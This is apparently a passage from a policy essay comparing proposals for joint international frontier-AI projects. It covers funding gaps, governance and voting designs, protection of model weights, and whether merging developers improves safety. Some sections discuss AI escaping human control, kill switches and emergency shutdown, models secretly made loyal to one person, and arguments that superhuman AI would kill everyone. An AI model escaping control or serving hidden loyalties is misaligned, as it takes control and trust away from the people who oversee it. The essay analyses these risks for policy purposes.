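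Pay would be one obstacle. The centre assumes an average of €500,000 a year, which is generous for a public laboratory, but Juijn and colleagues themselves report that companies like Google DeepMind offer top researchers millions of dollars in equity. Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee, according to Epoch AI, so it can outbid almost anyone for the few people it most wants to keep. Europe also loses some of the AI researchers it trains. Of those who went to graduate school there, 71% still work in Europe and more than 13% have gone to the United States.

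Researchers care about more than money, and some of the best-known have publicly objected to how AI companies work. Britain's AI Safety Institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the International Centre for Future Generations cites this as a model for recruiting people who then attract others. But the institute tests models, which takes far less compute than developing them. Researchers who want to train frontier models will ask how many chips they can use, so a project with too few will probably struggle to recruit them.

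A joint project would have less trouble finding experts to prepare data. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the most expensive training data comes from specialists who write and grade examples, and that companies pay for this work privately. Ten governments could split the cost, and they already employ many of the doctors, engineers and translators who could do the work.

### Can better methods replace scale?

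If a consortium can't match the leaders' spending, it might still match their results by spending better. Abecassis and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek and France's Mistral, which in the memo achieved performance "below but comparable to" that of frontier models for less money. (In the OECD essay, the word "below" has gone.)

DeepSeek is the stronger example. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in 2.8 million GPU-hours for about $5.6 million. EFAI's reported allotment would pay for 36 such runs a year. V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o. But DeepSeek stated that the price covered only the final run and left out all earlier research and experiments. V3 also came out seven months after GPT-4o, when everyone could train a model of that quality more cheaply.

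Mistral is weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about as much compute to train as GPT-4, released sixteen months earlier. Around that time, the best European model ranked eleventh on a popular leaderboard, according to Juijn and colleagues. Mistral spent less than the leading developers and its model was behind theirs, as expected if scale matters.

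Large companies also use clever methods, and their scale helps them find those methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly because xAI lacked some of its rivals' improvements. That supports the memo's view that compute alone isn't enough. But the rivals found their improvements by using enormous amounts of compute on experiments, according to the same article.

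The cost of any given capability falls fast. Juijn and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, was about as good as the original GPT-4 and 100 to 200 times cheaper to use. They add that OpenAI had to build the big model before it could make the small one. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that total spending continues to rise because use is growing faster than costs are falling.

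Suppose better chips and methods cut the cost of training a model of a given capability by two-thirds each year, while the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold. The leader's effective resources then grow about tenfold a year (3 × 3.5). A project with equally good methods and a tenth of the leader's budget would be about a year behind. If its budget stayed the same, its models would still improve every year, but it would fall roughly six months further behind each year.

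A model a year behind the frontier may not be good enough, because a consortium could spend billions on it and still end up with something worse than a model anyone can download for free. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Z.ai has far less money than the American leaders, so its success suggests that a capable team can do better than the simple calculation implies. A joint project could also start from an open model and improve it, though it would then depend on Chinese companies continuing to release them.

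A pooled project's remaining option is to develop a different kind of AI. Juijn and colleagues advise Europe to run three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches, such as systems that combine neural networks with formal logic, rather than compete with American companies at what they already do well. Abecassis and colleagues similarly recommend many small exploratory efforts alongside a few large runs. Exploratory research is probably the best use of a budget like EFAI's. But Juijn and colleagues expect any successful approach to need a great deal of compute before it can compete, because many different kinds of model have improved with scale. A small laboratory that discovered such an approach could therefore still need a large laboratory's compute to exploit it.

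Growth in the leaders' spending may also slow. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their businesses generate, although in August it found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. If spending levelled off, a consortium with a steady budget would stop falling further behind. Otherwise, its members would have to raise their contributions 3.5-fold every year to stay equally far behind. A project that began with €1 billion in 2027 would need about €12 billion in 2029 and €43 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure alone is more than the Centre for Future Generations asked for over three years.

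## How would a joint project be owned, governed and secured?

Governments that joined a frontier project would have to pay more every year to stay near the leaders, and few will do so without knowing how much influence and access they would get in return. Most proposals leave these terms for later negotiation. Five cover them in some detail, and they differ most on whether one country should be in charge and whether anyone outside the project may still train frontier models.

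### Five designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the earliest full plan for an exclusive project. It proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced models. Member states would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ operations and make cloud providers stop them. They would also refuse to export AI chips to countries that stayed out or cheated. Any country could join, perhaps with the United States and China as early backers, but only vetted researchers would see the most advanced work.

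The cap was low even in 2023. GPT-4 had used about 20 times the compute it allowed, and in 2024 DeepSeek's cheap V3 model used three times the limit. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, keeps the cap and adds a lower "danger threshold", above which MAGIC or a regulator it has certified would supervise training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) turns the two thresholds into draft articles, using principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

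Brundage hopes to merge frontier work by agreement, at least at first. A growing coalition of companies and countries would start by building highly secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, and only then pool their methods and compute to build systems far more capable than people. Countries outside the coalition could keep training frontier models, at least initially. Brundage wants the United States to lead, and its closest intelligence partners and the main chip-producing countries to join early. He also thinks the coalition can't put off the question of China for long.

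The Centre for Future Generations proposes the most complete structure for a joint laboratory. EU countries and a few close partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada, would send representatives to a governing board, and an executive director would run the laboratory day to day. One independent panel would check that the laboratory kept to its mission, and another would advise on when to scale up or release a model. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no vote. The laboratory would compete with outside developers instead of replacing them.

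Belfield wants the United States to lead a partnership with its allies and private companies. The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, train one model as a pilot, and then decide every year or two whether to build a larger cluster. If all went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time. Belfield says this would not ban private frontier training, but it may have the same effect on companies that can't buy the newest chips.

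Forethought also puts the United States in charge, but gives its partners formal rights. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Forethought chose Intelsat as its model because it expects AGI to be mainly a commercial technology rather than a military or scientific one. Forethought's full plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty in plain English for an organisation called Intelsat for AGI. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making chips. Taiwan is also essential to making chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

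Members of the proposed Intelsat for AGI would need its permission to train any model above 10²⁷ operations outside the project. The largest training runs have probably passed that limit already. The author expects many of the plan's details to be wrong and gives them mainly so that others can criticise them.

| | MAGIC | Brundage's merged project | The centre's European laboratory | Belfield's allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
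|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country | The US and allies first, eventually everyone | EU countries and close partners | The US and democratic allies | Nine founders; others can buy in |
| Companies | No seat | Join and contribute | Fund and advise, no vote | Partners and contractors | Contractors and shareholders, no vote |
| Rival training | Banned above 10²⁴ operations | Allowed at first | Allowed | Squeezed through chip sales | Needs permission above 10²⁷ operations |
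| Votes | No rule | Left open; some decisions by people chosen at random | Partly weighted by money; supermajority for major decisions | The US government decides | Weighted by shares, 52% for the US; two-thirds for major decisions |
| Funding | Member states, with no formula | Compute and staff, in growing steps | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly upfront commitments | Allies, companies and investors | Members buy shares |
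| Site | A neutral country, such as Singapore | One or several | One secure centre, with other work spread out | The US | Half the compute in the US, half in other founding countries |
| Security | No internet connection; closely watched staff | Highest level before members pool capabilities | Two tiers, by sensitivity | Run by US security agencies | Encrypted weights split among founders; kill switches |
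| Who may use the models | Members, after safety checks | Everyone, mostly in weaker versions | Depends on how dangerous the model is | Users in member countries | Members, and other countries that keep the rules |

### Who has the last word?

In both the European laboratory and Intelsat for AGI, a country's votes would depend at least partly on how much it pays. If a decision needs a share q of the votes, a member with a share w can pass it alone when w is at least q, and can block it alone when w is more than 1 − q.

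Suppose, for example, that ten countries build a laboratory together, Germany pays 40% of the cost, and major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If votes are proportional to payments, Germany can't pass a major decision alone, but it can block one, because the other nine have only 60% of the votes. If the members instead divide half of the votes equally and half by payment, Germany's share falls to 25% and it needs allies to block a decision. The Centre for Future Generations suggests a mixture like this, though without figures. It would also require a supermajority of all full members and a supermajority of the founders for some decisions, such as how to admit new members.

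A higher voting threshold makes blocking easier. At the International Monetary Fund, the biggest decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them with its share of about 16.5%.

Forethought's draft treaty gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. It reserves 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked members, and puts the remaining 23% up for sale. Most decisions need only a majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including choosing the company that builds the models, releasing a model and amending the treaty, need two-thirds. The United States and all the other founders together have 67% of the shares, so the United States would apparently need nearly everyone's support.

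But companies that buy shares get no votes, and the shares reserved for non-members may not carry votes either, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. The American share of the votes therefore depends on who buys shares.

| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes |
|---|---|
| Founders' shares only, before anyone else has bought in | 52 ÷ 67 = 78% |
| Founders' and reserved shares, with companies buying all the rest | 52 ÷ 77 = 68% |
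| Founders' shares and those for sale, with countries buying them all | 52 ÷ 90 = 58% |
| All shares, with countries buying all those for sale | 52% |

With 68% or 78% of the votes, the United States could make every major decision alone and even rewrite the treaty. The drafters could prevent this by counting votes as a percentage of all shares, including non-voting ones. But if companies then held the full 23% of shares available to them, major decisions would need 67 of the remaining 77 percentage points.

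A summary in the same note contains a much better safeguard, which the draft treaty omits. Major decisions would also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four founders could therefore stop the United States from releasing a model or changing the model's fundamental rules of behaviour. This power to block matters more to America's partners than the exact percentages.

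Belfield doubts that the United States would accept such limits. He considers unanimity, one vote per country, and a mix of equal and weighted votes like the IMF's, and finds that each could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He thinks the United States would more likely consult its partners and then make the decision itself. The partners could object or leave, and he expects that threat to keep American decisions acceptable to most of them.

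Brundage wants higher-stakes decisions to require broader consent, but has not settled which need a majority and which need consensus. He worries that a member with a secret AI project might use its vote to slow the others down while it catches up. To prevent this, he suggests giving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would be unlikely to have a stake in a rival project. However, they would depend on the joint project's experts for nearly all their information about it.

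MAGIC has no voting rule, which is a serious gap in a plan meant to include both the United States and China. Its members would decide when anyone in the world could train a more powerful model. The Baruch Plan failed partly over whether one country could veto punishment, and MAGIC's members would face the same question.

Some decisions would be too urgent for the members to vote on. Miotti proposes an emergency system that would detect danger, warn officials, and halt training or withdraw a model, with regular drills to measure how long this takes. The members would still have to agree on who could order a shutdown and who could approve a restart, which would probably be harder to settle.

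### How could the partners protect the weights?

RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of model weights from level 1 to level 5. The highest levels are meant to withstand determined attacks by states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Brundage wants the partners to reach level 5 before they pool their capabilities. Putting security first is the safest sequence, but it gives companies a reason to wait, because competitors outside the project could keep improving their models in the meantime.

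Strict security would change daily work. Hausenloy and colleagues would disconnect sensitive computers from the internet and divide researchers into groups that know only their own part of the work. Staff could go to prison for leaking secrets and could not work on similar AI after they left. Belfield describes government sites where people work in windowless rooms without their phones, need permission to travel to conferences, and answer questions about their finances and private lives. He expects such rules to slow research and put off recruits, who are already hard to attract on public salaries.

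An international project must also decide whose background checks to trust. Government laboratories often hire only citizens of their own country, but a project with ten member countries can't do that. If it accepted each member's checks, its security would depend on the most careless member. It could instead vet everyone itself, but it would need help from national intelligence services.

A single employee can take valuable secrets from a joint project. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up together. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where they helped the country build nuclear weapons. Hiring only citizens would not always prevent such theft, since several of the spies who gave American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union were Americans.

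Because a thief needs only one copy, the risk of theft also grows with the number of sites that hold the full weights. If each site had a 2% chance of losing them to a thief in any year, the yearly risk would be 2% with one site and about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) with ten.

Belfield considers two ways to give members access. Users could send requests to the partnership's own computers, so that no copy of the weights leaves them. Or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed operator in each country, under inspection, much as enrichment plants ship uranium to power stations. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, but a similar check would not reveal stolen weights, because copying them leaves the original in place.

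Forethought proposes encrypting the weights so that at least six of the nine founders must agree to unlock them. It suggests dividing the key among the founders with a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. Suppose there are three founders, any two of whom can unlock the file, and the key is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. It gives each founder the height of the line at a different point, which is 11 at x = 1, 15 at x = 2 and 19 at x = 3. Any two founders can draw the line through their points and read off the key at x = 0. One founder alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point can have any height at x = 0. For six founders out of nine, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also use much larger numbers and a special kind of arithmetic.

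This protects a stored file well, but chips can't run or train an encrypted model in the ordinary way, so the weights are readable somewhere inside the data centre while the model is in use. Some chips have a protected area that is harder to steal from, but Brundage wrote that it was too small for a full-sized model. The scheme also fits poorly with the voting shares, because six of the other founders could unlock the model without American consent, which the United States would probably object to.

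### Would security rule out open publication?

CERN publishes its results, and many researchers would expect a public AI laboratory to do the same. Intelsat shared all its technical information with its members. A forum discussion called *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests that an AI version share only some of this information.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose checking MAGIC's research before sharing it, even with scientists in member countries, because they worry that a safety method could also have dangerous uses. For example, if MAGIC found a way to make a smaller, more understandable model as capable as a larger one, someone else could apply the method to the largest models and make them much more powerful.

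Brundage thinks too much secrecy would also be dangerous, since outsiders might think the project was trying to race ahead. He would be open about its goals and about who can change how a model behaves, and would protect employees who expose false claims by their managers. But he would test dividing the technical methods among staff so that no single leaker or defector knew them all. He accepts that this might make the project too secretive for outsiders to trust, in which case it would have to rely on having more compute than anyone else.

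The Centre for Future Generations would make openness the default and treat unjustified secrecy as a reason to end a research programme. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. Once models became too risky to publish, it would license the weights to trusted companies, and it would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them.

A project can publish its decisions and test results without necessarily helping a thief, so openness conflicts with security mainly over weights and training methods. The conflict is mild for a laboratory well behind the frontier, because its competitors already have better models. If the laboratory catches up, its members will want to publish less, and researchers who joined because of its openness may leave. Brundage proposes a partial solution in which outside scientists study the strongest models on site or through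 special connections, without receiving the weights.

### Who gets the benefits?

Members that pay will expect more than countries that don't, but a project that keeps everything for its members gives other countries a reason to steal its models or build their own. To satisfy both groups, Forethought proposes that shareholders divide 90% of the profits and that the other 10% go to all countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population.

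Suppose the project makes a profit of $100 billion. The United States would get about $52 billion, or $150 per American. India, if it kept the rules but bought no shares, would get about $0.9 billion, or 60 cents per Indian. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would get roughly $2,600 per person, because part of the payout is the same for each country. Of the three, only the United States would have paid for its share.

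Owning a share could be expensive. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Founders would invest in proportion to their shares, so the eight smaller ones would owe at least $150 billion between them. The draft has no rule for dividing this sum. An equal split would cost New Zealand nearly $19 billion, or about 7% of its yearly economic output.

Countries in good standing could also buy access to some of the models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. But the treaty does not guarantee a price or an amount of access. The project would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries were in good standing, and under some of the voting shares above, the United States could decide this alone. So a country might follow every rule and still lose its benefits in a dispute with the United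 States.

MAGIC would begin with specialised systems, for example to find medicines, and give the results to all members. Scientific discoveries are easier to share than profit, since one country's use of a discovery doesn't leave less for the others. Hausenloy and colleagues also want members to share later economic gains fairly, but give no formula.

Brundage goes further, arguing that everyone should benefit, whether or not their country joined, because everyone would bear the risks. People around the world could use weaker versions of the models and have limited access to the strongest. He leaves open which inventions would be free and which ones companies could sell, although firms would surely want an answer before they handed over their methods.

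Belfield would give the largest benefits to the United States. For a project without the United States, Abecassis and colleagues suggest that members contribute money, compute, data or staff and receive licences and access to match. Matching returns to contributions is simple if everyone pays cash, but much harder if one partner brings a supercomputer and another brings medical records. The Centre for Future Generations would let members share revenue. It would also give full members a vote and access to sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and get neither.

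The European Future AI Initiative will face a narrower version of the same problem. A non-profit normally can't pay dividends, so the private partners that promised €800 million will probably want early access, contracts or skilled staff in return. The founders would be wise to agree on these terms before the laboratory makes anything valuable.

### What happens when a member leaves?

A country that leaves a joint AI project may still have a copy of the weights, a data centre full of chips, and engineers who know how the training works, whereas one that leaves a joint particle accelerator can't take the machine with it. Abecassis and colleagues note that AI companies protect their methods mostly as trade secrets rather than with patents. If a former member secretly used such a method in its own data centres, the others would have trouble proving it.

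The Centre for Future Generations proposes the clearest rules for members that misbehave. The other members could suspend a country's vote, restrict its access to sensitive technology, and finally expel it for offences such as passing on secrets or deliberately obstructing the project. For members that want to leave, the centre points to CERN, whose members committed to pay for at least seven years. The centre expects AI chips to last about four years, so a seven-year commitment would have to cover replacing all the hardware at least once.

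An AI project could copy ITER's stricter rules on withdrawal. Members could not leave for the first ten years, the host can't leave at all, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs.

Forethought's draft has no clause on withdrawal. Without one, international law normally lets a state leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. A small member that left and trained its own large models would lose its trade in AI products. That threat would do little to keep the United States in, because it would have half of the compute on its territory and most of the votes on punishments.

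Departures are a greater threat to an exclusive project, because any country that leaves may become a rival. MAGIC's members could stop selling chips to a former member but could not easily recover the chips it already had. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness, since it lets a country withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

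In Belfield's partnership, the right to leave is the allies' main source of influence, and its value falls over time. Before the first cluster exists, they can withhold money, chips and researchers. Once a strong model is running in an American data centre, an ally that leaves loses access and takes little with it. Belfield's plan to grow in stages helps the allies, because the Americans would need new contributions every year or two. Allies would keep more influence if they contributed at each stage instead of promising everything at the start.

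The whole project might also fail. Brundage asks how the partners could close it down gracefully if it became an ineffective bureaucracy, but doesn't answer. The partners would have to decide who keeps the chips and whether each member may continue running the last model. A country that knows it can keep the model will feel safer joining, but will have less reason to stay once the model is finished.

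### Could the host take over?

The country hosting the data centres controls the electricity, the police and the borders, so it could seize the machines or order the staff to stop serving foreigners. Foreign partners have lost access to joint projects before. Britain and Canada sent scientists and research to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing the results. Britain then built its own bomb. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion for a uranium enrichment plant in France and acquired a right to a tenth of its output. After the Iranian revolution, Iran got its money back but never received any enriched uranium.

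Forethought takes the danger most seriously. Apart from dividing control of the weights, it would put half of the compute outside the United States and give every founder's leaders access to kill switches for the data centres. The aim is to make a takeover unprofitable. Suppose the finished project is worth 100 and the American share of it is 52. If the United States seized the project and the safeguards worked, it would have its own chips but no usable model, worth perhaps 30. If they failed, it would have all 100. With a probability p of failure, seizure pays when

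100p + 30(1 − p) > 52

which means when p is above about 31%. The safeguards could therefore be far from perfect and still deter the host, provided that it believed they would probably work. But a host that planned a takeover would first look for ways to disable the switches in its own buildings.

Kill switches carry their own risks. If one founder could use a switch alone, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, or threaten to. The summary leaves open whether a founder could do this, and the draft treaty doesn't mention kill switches. Forethought admits that the United States might refuse to accept them and suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. This would limit the damage from a mistake, but the United States would still have all of its own chips after a takeover.

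MAGIC proposes a neutral host, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. A small country would have less to gain from seizing the project and more to fear from other countries' reactions. But it would find it harder to protect the site from a great power and to supply it with electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre would use about a seventh as much electricity as all of Singapore does now.

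Belfield would put the clusters in the United States and have American agencies guard them. This should help prevent theft, but it would not protect the allied countries in the project from the United States itself, and they would have to rely on their influence in Washington. Brundage proposes protections for whistleblowers and a rule that nobody could remove the model weights without many people knowing. These measures would make a secret takeover harder, but they would not stop a government that acted openly after passing a law to allow it.

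A European laboratory would have better legal protection. EU law forbids member governments to search or expropriate the premises of EU bodies, and a partnership like EuroHPC has the same protection. If France seized such a laboratory, the other members could take it to the EU's Court of Justice. France usually obeys the court's rulings because it gains so much from the rest of the EU system, whereas no court has comparable power over the United States.

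Partners who don't trust the host could also insist on holding a working copy of the model in their own countries. They could then keep using it whatever the host did, but every extra copy makes theft more likely. For a model that mainly helps hospitals and tax offices, the copies are probably worth that risk. If the model could help someone design a biological weapon, the partners may have to choose between trusting the host and not building it together.

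## Would a joint project make AI safer?

Supporters of a joint project often promise that it would be safer than leaving AI to competing companies. Whether they are right depends on what happens to other developers' work. The project could replace all other frontier developers, compete with them, or leave frontier training to them and only study how to make AI safe. An argument for one of these designs may not apply to the others.

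### One project in place of all the others

A developer with a small lead can't be careful for long without losing that lead. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its closest American competitor and six months ahead of the best Chinese company. If it stops for three months to investigate a worrying test result, the American competitor overtakes it. If all the American companies were one project, that project could stop for up to six months before anyone else caught up.

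The plan for an Intelsat for AGI relies mainly on this argument. Forethought wants a coalition of democracies to have at least a short monopoly on building AGI, so that it can slow down while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. To get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. That would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for being able to pause later. Anyone who doubts that governments would pause has good reason to think this a bad trade.

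Fewer projects could also mean fewer chances of an accident. If each of n projects independently has a chance p of building a system that escapes human control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of disaster in each project | With one project | With five projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

On these numbers, merging helps most when each project's risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is tiny, merging can't reduce it by much, and if it is huge, one project is nearly as dangerous as five. The formula also assumes that projects fail independently and that a single failure is enough for disaster. But developers who use the same methods would tend to make the same mistakes, so five projects could be little more dangerous than one. And if other developers' systems could help contain a dangerous one, a single project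 would lack that protection.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that merging Western developers would probably do more harm than good, though its authors are very unsure. They expect a merger to reduce racing less than people hope, because teams inside one project can race each other and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

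Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead over China, but bureaucracy might slow the project down. China could also respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for instance with a blockade of Taiwan. A government that had justified the project to voters as a way to beat China would also find it hard to stop at the crucial moment.

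A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft, and the American government would probably help to protect them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start earlier. Suppose separate companies have a six-month lead over China and a 10% chance of losing all of it to theft, so their average lead is 5.4 months. If merging lengthens the lead to nine months but raises the chance of theft to 40%, the average is still 5.4 months. The merged project could at least use that time for safety, whereas separate companies would use much of it to race each other.

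The 2024 note's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. If a company today secretly trained a model to be loyal to its chief executive, its rivals would have the skill and the motive to expose it. A single project would have no such rivals. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so a few people could keep them. Its close ties to the American government would make it more useful to anyone planning a coup. The project could adopt a rule that lets many companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could later drop the rule, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell to survive.

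A project run by several countries would partly address this. In its later plan, Forethought assumes that each government would fear being shut out by the others and would therefore insist on checks. Its draft treaty would also forbid making the AI loyal to any one country or person. These safeguards are a good reason to prefer a coalition to a project run by the American government alone, but a weaker reason to prefer it to several well-regulated companies, because there would still be only one project and the United States would hold most of the votes.

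A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, so it might provoke less racing. The same plan rejects this option as less feasible, partly because a Security Council veto could paralyse the project.

People who agree about all these mechanisms can still disagree about merging, because they estimate the danger differently. The 2024 note puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, and says many others would put it higher. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept more risk of dictatorship to reduce it. The later plan gives two reasons for growing more hesitant about a joint project: AI's improvement of its own software now looks likely to be less explosive, and companies may solve the problem of controlling AI for ordinary commercial reasons. If both are right, the extra time a monopoly would provide is unnecessary.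 These are factual questions that nobody can settle yet, but whether a project with enormous power would go on obeying its own rules is a political question.

A more limited monopoly might keep much of the benefit. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and to let companies develop useful ones such as forecasting. This would give companies less reason to resist and other countries less reason to race. But a model that is very good at programming and science already has most of the abilities needed for AI research, and the proposal's author isn't sure developers can separate the two.

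According to the same series, the first project to build AGI might become so powerful that it would in effect be a world government. Forethought sees this as a further reason to put several democracies in charge, under temporary rules, and to offer benefits and reassurances to countries outside the project, but it could equally be a reason not to build such a project at all.

### One more competitor

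The International Centre for Future Generations expects a European CERN for AI to advance more trustworthy AI, and warns that doing nothing also carries safety risks. A public laboratory could test careful methods, publish them, and teach regulators how developers build these systems. But if it competed with the existing companies, it would not end their race, and sceptics argue that adding another developer would speed it up.

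Anthropic's history gives some support to each side. Its founders wanted to work at the frontier with more attention to safety. In September 2023 the company published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The British government had also asked companies for such policies before its November 2023 AI summit, so Anthropic's example was only part of the cause. Anthropic also became another strong competitor that the others had to keep up with.

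Anthropic's effects on the industry's standards and speed both depended on its being near the frontier. A joint project a year behind would have much less effect on either. The leader's freedom to slow down depends on how close its nearest rival is, so a laboratory far behind doesn't affect it. The leader also has little reason to copy such a laboratory. Supporters who say a trailing laboratory would set the industry's standard and critics who say it would speed the industry up are probably both exaggerating its importance.

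A laboratory that trails the leaders can still make AI more dangerous. DeepSeek was behind the American leaders in January 2025, but its success alarmed American politicians, who cited it as a reason to move faster. A project run by allies would probably cause less alarm. A trailing laboratory could also speed up the leaders by publishing a better training method. And if its own model was capable enough to be dangerous, thieves would have another place to steal such a model from.

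The European Commission's safety plans don't depend on a European frontier model. Von der Leyen said in her annual speech in September 2026 that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it itself. Joana Soares and Ramsha Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, called this a major shift from the year before, when European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". According to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), she proposed that the Commission bring the main frontier companies together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", and that it work with like-minded partners on testing models, verifying agreements and early warning. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) names Canada and Britain among the partners.

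Eleven weeks later the Commission helped launch EFAI. This was consistent, since EFAI may be worthwhile for science, industry or independence. But a government that wanted only to make AI safer could do more with the same money by funding safety research.

### A project for safety research alone

Others had already called for a CERN or a Manhattan Project for AI safety when *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, described how such a project might look. The project would recruit leading experts to study how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse, and would have its own engineers and a great deal of compute. Safety research benefits everyone, including those who don't pay for it, so each company and country tends to spend too little. A joint project could correct this without requiring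 anyone to give up a lead.

Safety researchers may do better work inside AI companies, where they can see how the newest models are made, than in a joint project. If the project hired them away, the companies would have fewer people to notice problems. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts in both places, but someone who depends on a company for half their salary may hesitate to publish results that embarrass it.

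The other difficulty, getting access to the companies' models, depends on the kind of research. Testers can look for dangerous abilities by sending a model questions, without having its weights. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, needs the weights, but researchers can often use an older model. The project could therefore do useful work without the weights of the newest models, though it might miss problems that appear only in the most capable systems.

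Governments have built several parts of this since 2023, but not the central laboratory. National safety institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network in November 2024 and have run joint tests. In July 2025 Britain's institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose partners include Canada's institute, Amazon and Anthropic. The partners are pooling resources, but on a small scale compared with the industry's spending, since Anthropic alone spent about £15 million on compute every four or five hours in the summer of 2026.

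The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) shows how much two close allies are willing to cooperate on AI security. In October the two governments promised to exchange information about frontier risks and testing methods, using secret intelligence channels where necessary, and to work on common standards. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The announcement mentions no shared laboratory, computers or budget.

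Private donors are funding related work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for projects on what middle powers can do, such as testing AI independently or acting as neutral parties that check whether others keep an agreement. Grants of this size can pay for researchers but not a large data centre.

A much larger safety project looks feasible. A tenth of EFAI's reported GPU-hours would keep over 1,100 chips running all year, enough for many experiments on open-weight models. The harder problem is getting companies to use the results. If a safety method makes a model slower or more expensive, a company under pressure from competitors may ignore it unless a regulator requires it.

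### If nobody knows how to build it safely

In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject joint development however well governments design it. They expect AI that is smarter than people to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present knowledge, and they compare a joint project to a group of alchemists, who can't turn lead into gold any better than a single alchemist can. They argue that a joint project would also need a ban on development by everyone else, because otherwise it would have no time to be careful. If the world did agree on a ban, they see no reason to exempt one institute.

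In the table above, they would put the danger in the bottom row or lower, where the number of projects hardly matters. Better voting rules and security wouldn't help either, because a well-governed project would still use methods that don't work.

Their second argument is about institutions. Even if the project's rules allowed it to stop, brilliant scientists would promise cures for cancer, and someone would have to refuse thousands of research proposals over decades. Their examples are Chernobyl, where operators went ahead with a safety test in 1986 after several earlier attempts had failed, and the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in January of that year after repeated delays. In both cases, they argue, another postponement would have been embarrassing. They say they are less sure about institutions than about AI.

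These two examples may be unrepresentative, because both ended in disaster and people seldom write about the launches that officials rightly called off. Some officials do keep refusing. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration blocked the sale of thalidomide from 1960, despite repeated pressure from the manufacturer, until doctors found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Unlike Kelsey, however, the people who run an AI laboratory would be judging their own organisation's product.

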